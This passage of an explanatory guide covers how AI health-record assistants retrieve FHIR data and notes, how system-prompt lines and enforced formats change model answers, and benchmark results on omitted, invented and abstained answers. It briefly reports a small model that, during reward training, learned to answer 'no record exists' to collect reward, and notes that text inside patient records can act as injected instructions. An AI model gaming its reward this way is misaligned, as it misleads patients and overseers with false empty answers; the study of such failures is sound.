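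#### Ranking by meaning

To search by meaning, the software splits the notes into passages and uses a neural network to turn each passage into an embedding, the same kind of list of numbers that SensorLM uses for sensor signals. It does the same with the question, and then measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. For a question *q* and a passage *d*, this is the cosine similarity:

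$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q_1d_1+q_2d_2+\dots+q_md_m}{\sqrt{q_1^2+\dots+q_m^2}\;\sqrt{d_1^2+\dots+d_m^2}}$$

A result of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means no similarity. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. The question is (2, 1, 1), a passage about back pain is (2, 1, 0), the kidney note is (1, 2, 1) and an eye test is (1, 0, −1). For the kidney note, the top of the fraction is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and the bottom is √6 × √6 = 6, so the similarity is 0.83. The similarity is 0.91 for the back-pain passage and 0.29 for the eye test.

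The kidney note scores well here because a network trained on a lot of medical text places "NSAIDs" near "ibuprofen". The model receives the note only if the software keeps enough passages. If 40 passages about back pain score higher, the note is included when the software keeps 50 passages but not when it keeps 10. Cahoon and colleagues kept 50 documents, which came to about 50,000 tokens per patient.

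When a system ranks passages by how closely their meaning matches the question, it ignores their dates. This helps it find an old diagnosis, such as one from 2019. But when the patient asks for the latest result, an old passage about the same test may score just as high. The developer therefore has to give the model the date of every passage or sort the passages by date after ranking them.

#### Searching more than once

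When the model searches the records itself, it writes a query, reads the results, and then either searches again or answers. The developer usually limits the number of searches.

The model's first query might be "ibuprofen back pain", which returns the same notes as before. But a model with good medical knowledge might also search for conditions and drugs that can make ibuprofen dangerous, such as kidney disease, stomach ulcers, heart failure and blood thinners. A search for "kidney" may return nothing, because the specialist wrote "CKD" (chronic kidney disease), but a search for "CKD" or "NSAIDs" will return the note.

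Repeated searching can therefore find the note even with plain keywords, unless the model stops too early because the first results already seem to answer the question. In the tests by Cahoon and colleagues, repeated keyword searches recovered no more of the relevant facts than a single search by meaning. A developer could make repeated searching more dependable for questions about drugs by always including searches for kidney disease, allergies and current medications, however the patient phrases the question.

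### Querying the structured data

All these methods treat the record as text. Because FHIR data have types, codes and dates, software can also request specific data. The query `Condition?patient=123` returns every diagnosis on the man's list, including ones from decades ago, and the result is usually short. It would have found the kidney disease if the specialist had entered it on that list.

In this case it returns a list without kidney disease, and the model may take that as evidence that his kidneys are fine. A query for past eGFR results could still reveal the problem if a later blood test included that value. Otherwise the diagnosis exists only as text, and structured queries will miss it.

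#### LLMonFHIR

Schmiedmayer and colleagues built LLMonFHIR, a phone app that gives patients this kind of access. It takes FHIR records from Apple Health, which handles the sign-in at each hospital. The model receives a list of the available resources, each with its type, name and date, and calls a function to fetch the ones it needs. For example, the system prompt printed in *LLM on FHIR* (2024), an earlier paper on the app, requires the model to call the function "get_resources" first to find allergy records when a user asks about allergies.

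The full list can be too long, since some records have more than 10,000 resources, so the app shortens it first. It keeps only active outpatient medications and the latest entry for each kind of measurement, lab value or condition. This is a sensible way to save space, but it means the model can't answer questions about how a value has changed. If a woman's eGFR had fallen from 74 to 58, her list would include only the 58. Schmiedmayer and colleagues planned to let the model request older entries by date.

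Five doctors tested the app with seven questions about six synthetic patients, producing 210 answers. The median scores for accuracy, clarity and relevance were all 5 out of 5. But scores on the question about recent lab values covered the whole range, largely because the model often failed to fetch the right results. When the doctors each asked for a summary of the same patient's conditions, the model had access to the same list every time, but no two summaries were identical and about 20% left out conditions.

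#### FHIR-AgentBench

Synthetic patients tend to have tidier records than real ones. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) used real hospital records with identifying details removed, and 2,931 questions based on ones collected from health professionals. The average record had about 9,000 resources and was about 3 million tokens long in its original format. Answering most questions required no more than two of those resources, but the model had to find them.

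| Method, with o4-mini | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One attempt, model writes a FHIR query | 25% |
| One attempt, model picks a resource type | 22% |
| One attempt, picks a type and runs code on the results | 33% |
| Several rounds, no code | 20% |
| Several rounds, with code | 50% |

The model fetched more of the right resources when it had several rounds to do so, but without code it could make little use of them. It received every resource of a given type, often hundreds, and had to count or compare them by reading.

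Lee and colleagues also show some of the errors. When asked how often a patient had ostomy output (waste collected through a surgical opening), the model searched 98 Procedure resources, found no match and answered zero. The correct answer was 68, but the model missed these measurements because the hospital stored them as Observations. In another case, the model searched for breathing rates under the standard international code, but the hospital used its own code. In a third, it searched the prescriptions for the drug famotidine and again answered zero, because each prescription only linked to a separate resource containing the drug's name.

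These searches returned no results and no error message, and the model reported that there were no matching records. If it missed a prescription for a blood thinner in the same way, it could tell the man that none of his drugs conflicts with ibuprofen. A developer can't treat every empty result as a mistake, because the correct answer to about 24% of the questions was that no matching record existed.

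Knorr and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by letting it query the records thousands of times and rewarding correct answers. Its score on 424 of the questions rose from 20% to 77%, while GLM-5, a far larger model without this training, scored 59%. Early in training, Qwen3-8B learned to answer that no record existed, which was the easiest way to earn a reward. It learned to search properly only later.

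Some of this gain probably comes from learning how one hospital files its data, since all the questions were about the same 100 patients on the same server. The gain may not carry over to an assistant that connects to hundreds of hospitals. Knorr and colleagues consider 77% well below what high-stakes clinical use requires.

The wording of a question also affects accuracy. *FHIRPath-QA* (2026) tested small models from 2024 and 2025, and no method answered more than 42% of questions correctly. Clinicians' wording seemed to help when the model looked through retrieved resources, perhaps because technical terms match the text in the record. When the model had to write the query first, it did better with patients' wording.

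A failed search can even produce a correct answer, because a model that finds nothing will report insufficient evidence and will sometimes be right by accident. Once it finds the data, it also has to interpret them, and any mistakes it makes there become visible. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026) reports that extra guidance helped models complete more tasks but lowered their agreement with the reference label "insufficient evidence".

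### Turning the selection into text

The developer still has to put the selected resources into the prompt as text. They can paste in the original format, but its brackets and field names use a lot of tokens. Writing the Observation above as "27 November 2026: eGFR 58" takes fewer.

That short line leaves out the unit, the hospital and the status. Omitting the status is the riskiest. In FHIR, a prescription can be "active" or "stopped", and a diagnosis can be "resolved" or "refuted". If the conversion keeps only names and dates, a drug the man stopped last year looks the same as one he takes every morning, even though the hospital's record was correct.

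### Old, copied and missing entries

The habit of copying old text into new notes can make an old fact easier to find. If someone had pasted the kidney line into a note from 2025, the newest-notes method would have found it. But copies also make searching harder. If 200 of the 600 notes contained "NSAIDs", the word's weight in BM25 would fall from 5.1 to 1.1. In a search by meaning, 50 nearly identical passages could fill all 50 places and exclude every other passage.

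Removing duplicates solves this, but the software should keep the first and last dates on which each passage appears. The first shows roughly when a doctor made the diagnosis, and the last shows when someone most recently repeated it. Without these dates, the model may give a muddled account of what happened. When Cahoon and colleagues asked about a patient's latest bone marrow biopsy, a model given the recent notes contradicted itself about whether the patient had had one.

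Entries in a medical record can conflict. Suppose a specialist diagnosed a man with chronic kidney disease, and in 2024 an emergency doctor wrote "no significant medical history" because the man didn't mention his kidneys. Keeping only the newest entry would discard the diagnosis. That approach works well for lab values, where the patient wants the current number, but chronic kidney disease rarely goes away, and a specialist's diagnosis deserves more weight than a hurried emergency room note. The prompt should therefore include both entries, with their dates and authors.

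In Health in ChatGPT, a user's own edits can conflict with the medical record. For example, a user may mark a drug as stopped while the hospital still lists it as active. ChatGPT can also create memories from conversations about health, so a remark about taking ibuprofen every day may come up again after the user has stopped. OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page which of these sources takes priority.

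Finally, the note may never have reached the app. Perhaps the man connected his family doctor and the local hospital but not the kidney clinic, or the clinic isn't among the providers OpenAI supports. Users can ask OpenAI to add a provider, but none of the selection methods can find the clinic's notes until the clinic is connected.

If a man's kidney clinic isn't connected to the assistant, the prompt looks the same as it would for a man with healthy kidneys. The assistant can still protect him by telling him which providers' records it used and asking whether a doctor has ever mentioned a problem with his kidneys.

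## What can a system prompt make the model do?

A developer can write in the system prompt that the assistant should tell users which hospitals' records it used. The model will usually do this, but not always, because a system prompt makes some answers more likely without ruling any out.

Developers train language models to give the system prompt extra weight. The training includes many conversations that open with a system prompt, and it rewards answers that follow the prompt even when the user asks for something else. This works well enough that most products depend on it, but no separate software makes the model follow the system prompt.

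### How an instruction changes the odds

At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here *s* is a token's score, and the sum runs over all the tokens the model could write next. Suppose the woman with the kidney result asks what her eGFR was in 2023, when she had no test. For simplicity, assume the model can answer only with a number, which it would have to invent, or with "no result". If the number scores 2 and "no result" scores 1, the model invents a number 73% of the time.

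Now the developer adds the line "Say when the record has no result", which raises the score of "no result" to 4 and lowers the chance of an invented number to 12%. Better wording might lower it further, but the formula never gives exactly zero.

Lowering the sampling temperature makes the model choose the highest-scoring token more often. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, which describes a hospital bedside system, sets it to 0.2 to make the wording more consistent. In the woman's case, a lower temperature would help only with the instruction in place. Without the instruction, the invented number has the higher score, so lowering the temperature would make the model produce that number nearly every time.

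The rest of the prompt also affects the model's answers. Text in a patient record can act as an instruction because the model receives it in the same stream of tokens as the developer's rules. Text that contains no instructions can also change an answer. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 physician-written cases, in which adding a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. False statements written in a medical style are even harder to guard against. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, researcher Eyal Klang warns that models can repeat a made-up recommendation from a discharge note as if it were standard care.

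### Enforced formats

Software can also control the form of an answer directly by blocking every token that would break a required format. If an app needs a number in its eGFR field, the software sets the probability of every non-digit token to zero. The model then has to write a number, even if it scored other tokens higher.

This makes the answer to the woman's question worse, because the model can no longer answer "no result". The chance of an invented number rises from 12% to 100%, even though the instruction is still in the prompt. The format should therefore allow an empty value, although a model may never use it. Guardian Angel never used the "N/A" option that Ahsan and colleagues gave it. A format that allows only one letter for the urgency of a case has a similar problem, because the model can't ask about symptoms.

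Another approach is to let the model write freely and check the answer afterwards. The bedside system in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* discards any response that isn't in the required three-sentence form or that mentions the patient's demographic group. It also rejects any number that it can't trace to the prompt, which "bounds fabrication but not misinterpretation". The woman's eGFR fell from 74 to 58, but the sentence "Your eGFR rose from 58 to 74" would pass the number check because both values are in her record.

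### A system prompt, line by line

Here is a short system prompt, constructed for this example, for an assistant like the one the woman uses:

```
1. You help one person understand their health records. You are
   not a doctor, and you cannot order tests or change prescriptions.
2. Answer only from the record supplied below.
3. For each fact, name the entry it comes from and its date.
4. If the record lacks something you need, say what is missing.
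5. Do not diagnose.
6. If the person describes a warning sign, such as chest pain or
   trouble breathing, tell them to get emergency care at once.
```

Real prompts are often much longer. HealthGPT is an experimental iPhone app from Stanford Biodesign Digital Health that answers questions about Apple Health data. It is open source, so anyone can read its instructions and change them.

Line 1 is meant to stop the model from acting as the woman's doctor, or from telling her that it has booked a repeat test when it can't. It may also lead the model to remind her of its limits, which models now do less often on their own. AuntMinnie's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* reports that medical disclaimers in model answers declined significantly between 2022 and 2025. But if every answer about her step count ends with advice to see a doctor, she will probably stop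 reading that advice, even when she needs it.

Line 2 is meant to prevent invented facts, but it also excludes more useful information than any other line in the prompt. The woman's record doesn't include the fact that ibuprofen can reduce kidney function, so a model that followed the line literally would have to leave that out. It might even refuse to tell her whether 58 is low, unless the laboratory had included a normal range.

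The line also makes the model rely on the record when the record is wrong. If the woman writes that she stopped taking ibuprofen in the spring, the model may still give the drug as the cause, because her message is not part of the record.

Line 3 lets her check an answer. If the model took March's 74 from a note written last week, she may notice from the entry's name and date. But the line makes answers longer, and even a simple statement such as "your eGFR fell by 16 points" needs two entries to support it. The model can also cite a real entry that doesn't support the sentence, and only checking the source would reveal this.

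Line 4 is meant to prevent guessing, but it can also cause too many refusals, because a record nearly always lacks something. The woman's file may not show whether she drank enough water before the blood test, but she would still want to know that her result had fallen. It is better to ask the model to name the missing information than to tell it to decline, since she may be able to supply it.

Line 5 should keep the model from telling her that she has chronic kidney disease after one low reading. But the word "diagnose" is vague. A model could avoid stating a diagnosis and still write that her results "point to early kidney disease", which she would understand the same way. A cautious model might also avoid repeating the diagnosis already in the notes of the man with the sore back, although it is the reason he shouldn't take ibuprofen.

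Line 6 is meant to keep the model from discussing laboratory values with someone who needs an ambulance. With this line, the model will send some people to hospital unnecessarily, such as a user who mentions the chest pain they had with a cough last winter. Listing examples also draws the model's attention to them, so it may respond less reliably to a sign that isn't listed, such as sudden weakness on one side of the body.

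The lines can conflict as well. The woman may describe chest pain that appears nowhere in her record. Line 6 calls for urgent advice, but that advice depends on general medical knowledge, which line 2 excludes. Most models would probably send her to emergency care anyway, but a developer shouldn't leave this to chance. Three of the lines could be rewritten like this:

```
2. Take facts about this person from the record and from what they
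   tell you. If the two disagree, point this out. You may use general
   medical knowledge to explain the facts, but make clear when you do.
5. Do not state that the person has a condition unless a clinician
   has recorded it. You may say what could explain a result and what
   a doctor might check.
6. Before anything else, check for warning signs of an emergency,
   including ones the person mentions only in passing. If there may
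   be one now, tell them to get emergency care at once.
```

This version answers the kidney question properly, but it leaves more to the model's judgement. Its statements about ibuprofen are also harder to check than those about her test results, because no entry in the record supports them.

### Warnings about false details

A developer can estimate an instruction's effect by running the same cases with and without it. A team led by Mahmud Omar tested a one-line warning this way in a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*. Medical Economics (2025) reports that physicians designed the 300 test cases, each containing one false medical detail. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two of the invented details, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign".

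The team gave the cases to six models, first as they were and then with a reminder that some of the information might be inaccurate. Without the reminder, the models accepted or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases. According to eMarketer's *Most GenAI chatbots are vulnerable to hallucinations*, the reminder reduced the average from 66% to 44%. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, Klang, one of the senior authors, describes this as "cutting those errors nearly in half", but the average fell by a third.

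These were fictional cases typed into a prompt, so they don't show how often real records contain such details. The warning tells the model to doubt the data it receives, while line 2 of the example, "answer only from the record", tells it to rely on them. If "serum neurostatin" appeared in the woman's file, a model that followed line 2 closely would report the result and cite the entry correctly. A warning could also make a model doubt a genuine but rare test, so a developer should count those cases too.

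The figure of 44% is out of date for stronger models. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-5. Without a warning in the prompt, GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. When the prompt told it to look out for false details, GPT-5's rate was 7.67%. A developer who switched to the newer model and dropped the warning might therefore have made their assistant worse.

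Other models respond much less. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a larger Mount Sinai-led experiment with 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models received unsafe clinical instructions and chose between harmful and safe actions in 601 cases, 501 of them synthetic and 100 from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records with identifying details removed. Short reminders to verify the request or refer it to someone else reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

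The study also shows that one good answer proves little. The researchers ran each case repeatedly, and in about a fifth of the groups of ten identical runs, the answers fell into more than one category. Some groups included both safe and harmful choices. A developer who tests a new line in the system prompt only once could easily get a safe answer and keep a line that fails on the next attempt.

### When the data are missing

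In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), Afrasyab, a physician in Sweden, tested something close to line 4 on four models from that year. Afrasyab altered 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam in two ways. One version removed the correct answer and added the option "None of the other answers is correct." The other removed the patient description and added the option that there was not enough information. The system prompt told the models that such an option might be present and to choose it if it fitted best.

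The table shows how often each model chose a wrong answer anyway.

| Model | Correct answer removed | Patient description removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6% | 15% |

The same models scored 92% to 96% on the unaltered questions, so they had the medical knowledge to answer them. A rerun with 300 questions gave error rates between 8% and 22%. Every altered question came with the invitation to abstain (decline to choose an answer), so the figures show how many errors remain with such an instruction, but not how many it prevented.

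Abstention tests like this can also count good answers as failures if the model didn't need the missing information. When Afrasyab removed the descriptions from a second set of questions, the apparent error rate rose to between 86% and 92% for all four models. Those questions were short, and a model could often answer them without the description.

Multiple-choice questions also differ from real conversations, so Afrasyab tested models on 50 health conversations with the second half of the user's last message removed. The share of confident answers that ignored the missing text ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 33% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, as graded by models from other companies. The true rates may be higher, because in a sample of 50 replies, the stricter of two independent clinicians found 52% appropriate, while the four grading models approved between 66% and 84%.

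*When Confidence Fails* (2026) found much lower rates of abstention. It also removed the correct answer, but offered the option "insufficient information", and even the better models chose this in fewer than 40% of cases. The wording may explain part of the difference. If a case describes a heart attack and "heart attack" is missing from the options, "none of these is correct" is true, but "insufficient information" arguably isn't, so a model that knows the answer has some reason not to choose it.

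A patient's record is a different kind of test, because it contains a lot of real information that may look like an answer. In *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) turned MIMIC-IV records into 385 synthetic conversations between patients and clinicians, then asked four models 1,500 questions about laboratory values and medications that the conversations did not mention. The correct response was always that the information was insufficient.

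| Model | Answered anyway, last visit only | Answered anyway, full history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 30% |

All four models answered more of these questions when they had the full history than when they had only the last visit. Some of the gap came from the automatic scorer, which missed abstentions that were long or unusually worded. With more lenient scoring, the average share answered with the full history fell from 24% to 16%, but it was still more than twice the average with the last visit. About half of the genuine errors were invented values.

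These results are not a reason to give an assistant less of the record. With only the last visit, the models found at most 16% of the laboratory values that the questions asked for, compared with at least 78% with the full history. A model that always abstained would score 100% on the unanswerable questions but be useless. Wang and colleagues also tried giving the models a table of each visit. The models then did best at looking up laboratory values, at around 90%, but they answered between 34% and 56% of the questions they should have declined. Tables may make models better at finding values but also more likely to give one when they should decline.

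Newer models won't necessarily abstain more often. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering (2026)* cites 2025 work by Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that training models to reason better reduced abstention by 24% on average. Still, the flagship models in Afrasyab's test went wrong in roughly 10% to 20% of cases. For a developer choosing a model now, that is a better starting estimate than the 44% from 2025, even though the tasks differ.

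Partly missing data are the hardest case. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs (2026)* tested whether a language model would decline to place events from clinical notes in time when it lacked the evidence. The model abstained on all 1,000 inputs that contained none of the evidence. When only the time cue was hidden, it answered 331 of 1,000, and just under half of those answers were correct. BERT, a much smaller, older model that the researchers had trained specifically on missing evidence, abstained on 98% of its inputs with a hidden time cue.

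In the woman's case, a model with no eGFR result at all would probably reply that the result was missing. If it had an undated result of 58, it might treat that as the new result. Besides asking for a general statement about missing data, line 4 could require the model to find a value, a unit and a date before it compares two results. An enforced format could include a date field for every result and allow "not found" as an entry. The model might still invent a date, but the developer could then check it against the record.

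## How often does the model miss or invent facts in a record?

A model that receives all of a patient's test results can still leave one out of its answer or invent one. To count these errors, researchers compare the model's answer with a reference answer they trust to be right. They split both into single facts, such as "her eGFR was 74 in March", and check which ones match.

Suppose the doctor of the woman with the kidney result asks, "How has her kidney function changed, and could a drug be the cause?" The reference has five facts: eGFR results of 76 last year, 74 in March, 63 in July and 58 last week, and ibuprofen on her medication list. The assistant's answer states eight facts. Four of them match the reference, but the answer omits the July result. The other four, which are not in the reference, are her blood pressure, her potassium level, a penicillin allergy and the date of her last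 visit.

Fact recall is therefore four out of the five reference facts, and fact precision is four out of the eight facts in the answer:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{4}{5}=0.8\qquad\text{precision}=\frac{4}{8}=0.5$$

The answer's precision is 0.5 because the doctor didn't need four of its eight facts, but all eight may be true. If the assistant had replaced the penicillin allergy with a made-up eGFR of 81 from 2023, when the woman had no test, the precision would still be 0.5. To find invented facts, someone has to check the extra facts against the record.

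Recall is also easy to misread, because a model can raise it by reporting everything it finds, which leaves the doctor with more to read. By contrast, the answer "Her eGFR was 58 last week" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.2.

### The Stanford benchmark

Cahoon and colleagues used both measures in their benchmark, BRIE (Benchmark for Retrieving Information in EHRs). It has 508 questions about the 68 Stanford patients with long histories. The questions are ones a doctor might ask when admitting a patient to the hospital.

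Gemini 2.5 Pro first turned each patient's older notes into a list of dated facts and removed the duplicates. It then used this list and the doctor's admission note to write questions that mattered for the admission but whose answers came only from the older facts.

Fifteen physicians checked the results against the full charts, with two reviewing each question. They judged 83.7% of the questions clinically relevant and 73.3% realistically phrased. They found 92.0% of the answers consistent with the chart and 89.8% complete.

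Both physicians reviewed 675 questions in full, and Cahoon and colleagues kept the 508 that were relevant and had an answer that at least one reviewer fully accepted. Both reviewers accepted the answer for only 308 of those. Most of the 50 disagreements that the researchers examined were about how much detail to include. Physicians with the whole chart in front of them can evidently disagree about what a complete answer is, so no model should be expected to reach a recall of 1.

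### What the models found

Cahoon and colleagues tested nine models and five ways of supplying the record. One method gave the model as many of the newest notes as fit in its context window, and another did the same with a limit of 180,000 tokens. Two others selected 50 passages, either by keywords or by similarity of meaning. The fifth, used only with two Claude models, had the model search the notes repeatedly. This made 38 combinations of model and method. The table shows the fact recall of six models.

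| Model | Newest notes, full window | Newest notes, 180,000 tokens | Keywords | Similarity | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.73 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.75 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.62 | – |

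Cahoon and colleagues give a range of 0.28 to 0.78 in their main text, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring highest. Their full results, which the table uses, range from 0.43 to 0.80. In both sets of figures, the best combination missed at least a fifth of the reference facts.

Similarity search did at least as well as giving the model the newest notes for eight of the nine models, and scored 0.01 lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The weakest model gained the most, perhaps because it had the most trouble finding information in a very long prompt. Similarity search also used 69% fewer tokens on average. A question that fills Claude Opus 4.7's context window costs about $5, compared with 25 cents for a question with 50 passages.

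Repeated search did worse than similarity search for both Claude models. The models were allowed up to 300 turns but usually stopped after a handful, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged about four. A better search tool might change this result, since this one matched keywords and showed only the first 100 characters of each note until the model opened it.

### Many omissions, few inventions

Precision was lower than recall for most combinations. With the newest notes, Claude Opus 4.7's precision was 0.43, so more than half the facts in a typical answer were not in the reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest precision, at 0.64, and its answers were usually the most concise.

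Cahoon and colleagues checked whether the extra facts were invented by having a model search the patient's notes for a passage supporting each fact in the answers to 50 questions. The model found one for 99.2% of the facts. The researchers conclude that these systems fail mainly by omitting facts rather than inventing them.

By a rough calculation, Claude Opus 4.7 omits facts about 14 times as often as it invents them. The median question has five reference facts. At the model's recall and precision, an answer to that question would contain about nine facts and miss one from the reference. If 0.8% of the facts it states are unsupported, about one answer in 14 would contain an invented fact. But a doctor who asks 20 questions a day would meet an invented fact more than once a day, and would have no obvious way of recognising it.

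In one case, a patient came in with stomach pain, and a doctor would want to know about earlier attacks of pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the episodes of December 2020 and May 2022 but left out hospital admissions in June and August 2022, when the patient's lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis, was normal. Everything in the answer was true, but a doctor who read it might assume too quickly that the pancreas was the cause again.

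One weakness of the 99.2% figure is that the checker accepted a fact if any note supported it, even if a later note contradicted it. If the woman stopped taking ibuprofen in the spring, "she takes ibuprofen" would still pass because older notes list the drug.

The other weakness is that every BRIE question has an answer in the record, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions from known facts. Models are more likely to invent something when the record has no answer, as they did on the unanswerable questions in ClinTraceBench. BRIE therefore shows only that models rarely invent facts when the record contains the answer.

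### Facts from one visit or several

Of the 508 questions, 276 need information about a single event and 232 need facts from several visits or notes. With the newest notes, average recall was 0.12 lower for the second group. Based on the overall scores, that means recall of about 0.75 for single-event questions and 0.63 for the others.

The gap was about the same for similarity search (0.13) and keyword search (0.14), but it grew to 0.20 when the Claude models searched repeatedly. This is surprising, because repeated search should suit such questions best. A model can use what it finds in one visit to choose its next search. But this works only if the model keeps searching, and after finding two relevant visits it may have little reason to look for a third.

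Cahoon and colleagues describe a stem-cell transplant patient with a worsening facial rash. The doctors suspected a widespread infection with the chickenpox virus. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were asked about the patient's earlier rashes and their treatment. All three left out that two earlier treatments had helped, and that the patient's long-standing rash depended on the dose of ponatinib, a leukaemia drug. These facts would have helped a doctor tell the old rash from the new one.

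Recall also varied by topic. With the newest notes, it was 0.76 for questions about scans and other diagnostic tests, 0.68 for other illnesses the patient had, and 0.67 for how a disease had progressed. A scan usually has one report, while the course of a disease may be spread over dozens of overlapping notes.

For 63 questions, at least one fact was more than 180,000 tokens back. Average recall on these questions was 0.25 lower than on the others when the model received the newest 180,000 tokens, and 0.16 lower when it received a full window. Recall did not drop significantly with the search methods, so they are the better choice for finding old facts.

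However, old facts account for only a small part of the omissions. If recall on those 63 questions rose by 0.25, the average over all 508 would rise by only about 0.03. Most of the missing facts were therefore in the prompt but left out by the model, and a larger context window would not fix this.

### How reliable the recall scores are

The scores may be too low, because many questions have more than one reasonable answer. A doctor who asks "How are her kidneys?" may want the latest eGFR or the whole trend, and a model that gives only the latest will score badly if the reference answer contains the trend. Cahoon and colleagues generated other interpretations of 100 of the questions, and four physicians approved at least one for 87 of them. When the researchers scored each answer against the reference that matched it best, average recall rose by 0.12. Some omissions remained even with this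 scoring, which favors the models by assuming that the doctor always meant the question the way the model answered it.

Cahoon and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to determine which facts matched, and compared its results on 50 answers with those of two people. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On recall, kappa was 0.51 between the model and one person, 0.60 between the model and the other, and 0.61 between the two people. The automatic grading was nearly as consistent as a second human grader, but the human graders often disagreed too.

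Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have had an advantage because it generated the reference answers it was scored against. Its precision may be high partly because it selected the same kinds of facts both times.

The scoring weights every fact equally. Leaving out the date of a visit lowers a model's score as much as leaving out a blood thinner, so a recall of 0.79 could be harmless for one patient and dangerous for another.

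All the patients came from one hospital system and had at least 100 notes, which makes them harder cases than most. The models also received only notes, without the tables of laboratory results and prescriptions that many assistants can use. Cahoon and colleagues repeated the process with 100 patients admitted in 2026, this time without physicians reviewing the questions. Qwen3.5 27B scored 0.70 on the new set and 0.73 on the original, so the result doesn't depend on one group of patients, though it may still depend on how Stanford's doctors write their notes.

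### Breast cancer records in Finland

In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores. They tested 14 open models on the records of 183 people from one Finnish region who had been screened or treated for breast cancer. For each patient, an oncologist had answered up to 21 fixed questions, such as which breast had the tumour. This gave 1,664 questions with known answers.

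The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 95.3% of the questions correctly in free text. A simple program that looked for matching words got 45.4%, so most of the questions required some understanding of the text. Models with extra training in medicine or Finnish were not consistently better than general ones.

An automatic grader marked 78 of Llama-3.1-70B's answers wrong, and an oncologist then reviewed them:

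| The oncologist's judgement | Answers |
|---|---|
| Correct after all | 15 |
| Wrong, but not clinically significant | 15 |
| Wrong and clinically significant | 48 |

The 48 serious errors are 2.9% of all answers and about three quarters of the 63 real errors. The true number of errors may be higher, because the oncologist did not review the answers that the grader had passed.

Saukkoriipi and colleagues also asked every question a second time in different words. They had turned off all randomness, so the same prompt always gave the same answer. Any change therefore came from the wording. In 38 cases, the grader marked one answer right and the other wrong. After the oncologist's review, 35 of these remained, including 16 in which one wording produced a correct answer and the other a clinically significant error.

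Sixteen cases are only about 1% of the questions, but a clinician normally asks just once. If the answer is wrong, the clinician can't tell from the screen that slightly different wording would have produced the right one.

A model's confidence could warn of errors if it matched how often the model was right. Saukkoriipi and colleagues tested this with a multiple-choice version of the questions. Llama-3.1-70B's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points, mostly because its confidence was too low. The average gap was 4 points for Llama-3.3-70B, which was nearly as accurate. A hospital that wants a person to review uncertain answers might do better with Llama-3.3-70B.

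The accuracy figures also apply only to the exact version tested. Hospitals that run models on their own computers often compress them by storing their internal numbers with fewer bits. Llama-3.1-70B normally uses 16 bits per number. Its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.1% with 4 bits, but to 65.1% with 8. The milder compression unexpectedly did more damage, probably because of the particular method used, so a hospital would have to test its own version to know how accurate it is.

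### Why narrow questions get better scores

The Finnish accuracy of 95% counts each answer as right or wrong, while the Stanford recall of 79% gives partial credit for each fact. Partial credit should make the Stanford scores higher, so the gap must come from differences between the tasks.

The Finnish records were much shorter than the Stanford records, some of which had millions of tokens. The longest Finnish record had 5,508 words, which fits easily into a modern context window. Even so, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on the Finnish records fell slightly with length, from 96.4% on the shortest quarter to 93.8% on the longest.

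The Finnish prompts also listed the possible answers. When the options are "left", "right" and "unknown", the model has one specific fact to find and can stop once it finds it. A question about the history of a patient's kidneys doesn't specify how many results to find. The model has to work out which ones belong in the answer, and if it has found three of the four eGFR values, it has no indication that one is missing.

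The Finnish study also left out questions that the oncologist answered inconsistently. The oncologist answered 1,927 questions twice, two months apart, and Saukkoriipi and colleagues kept only the 87.4% with matching answers. They needed answers they could trust, but dropping the others probably removed many of the hardest questions. The 95.3% therefore applies only to questions that the oncologist answered the same way both times.

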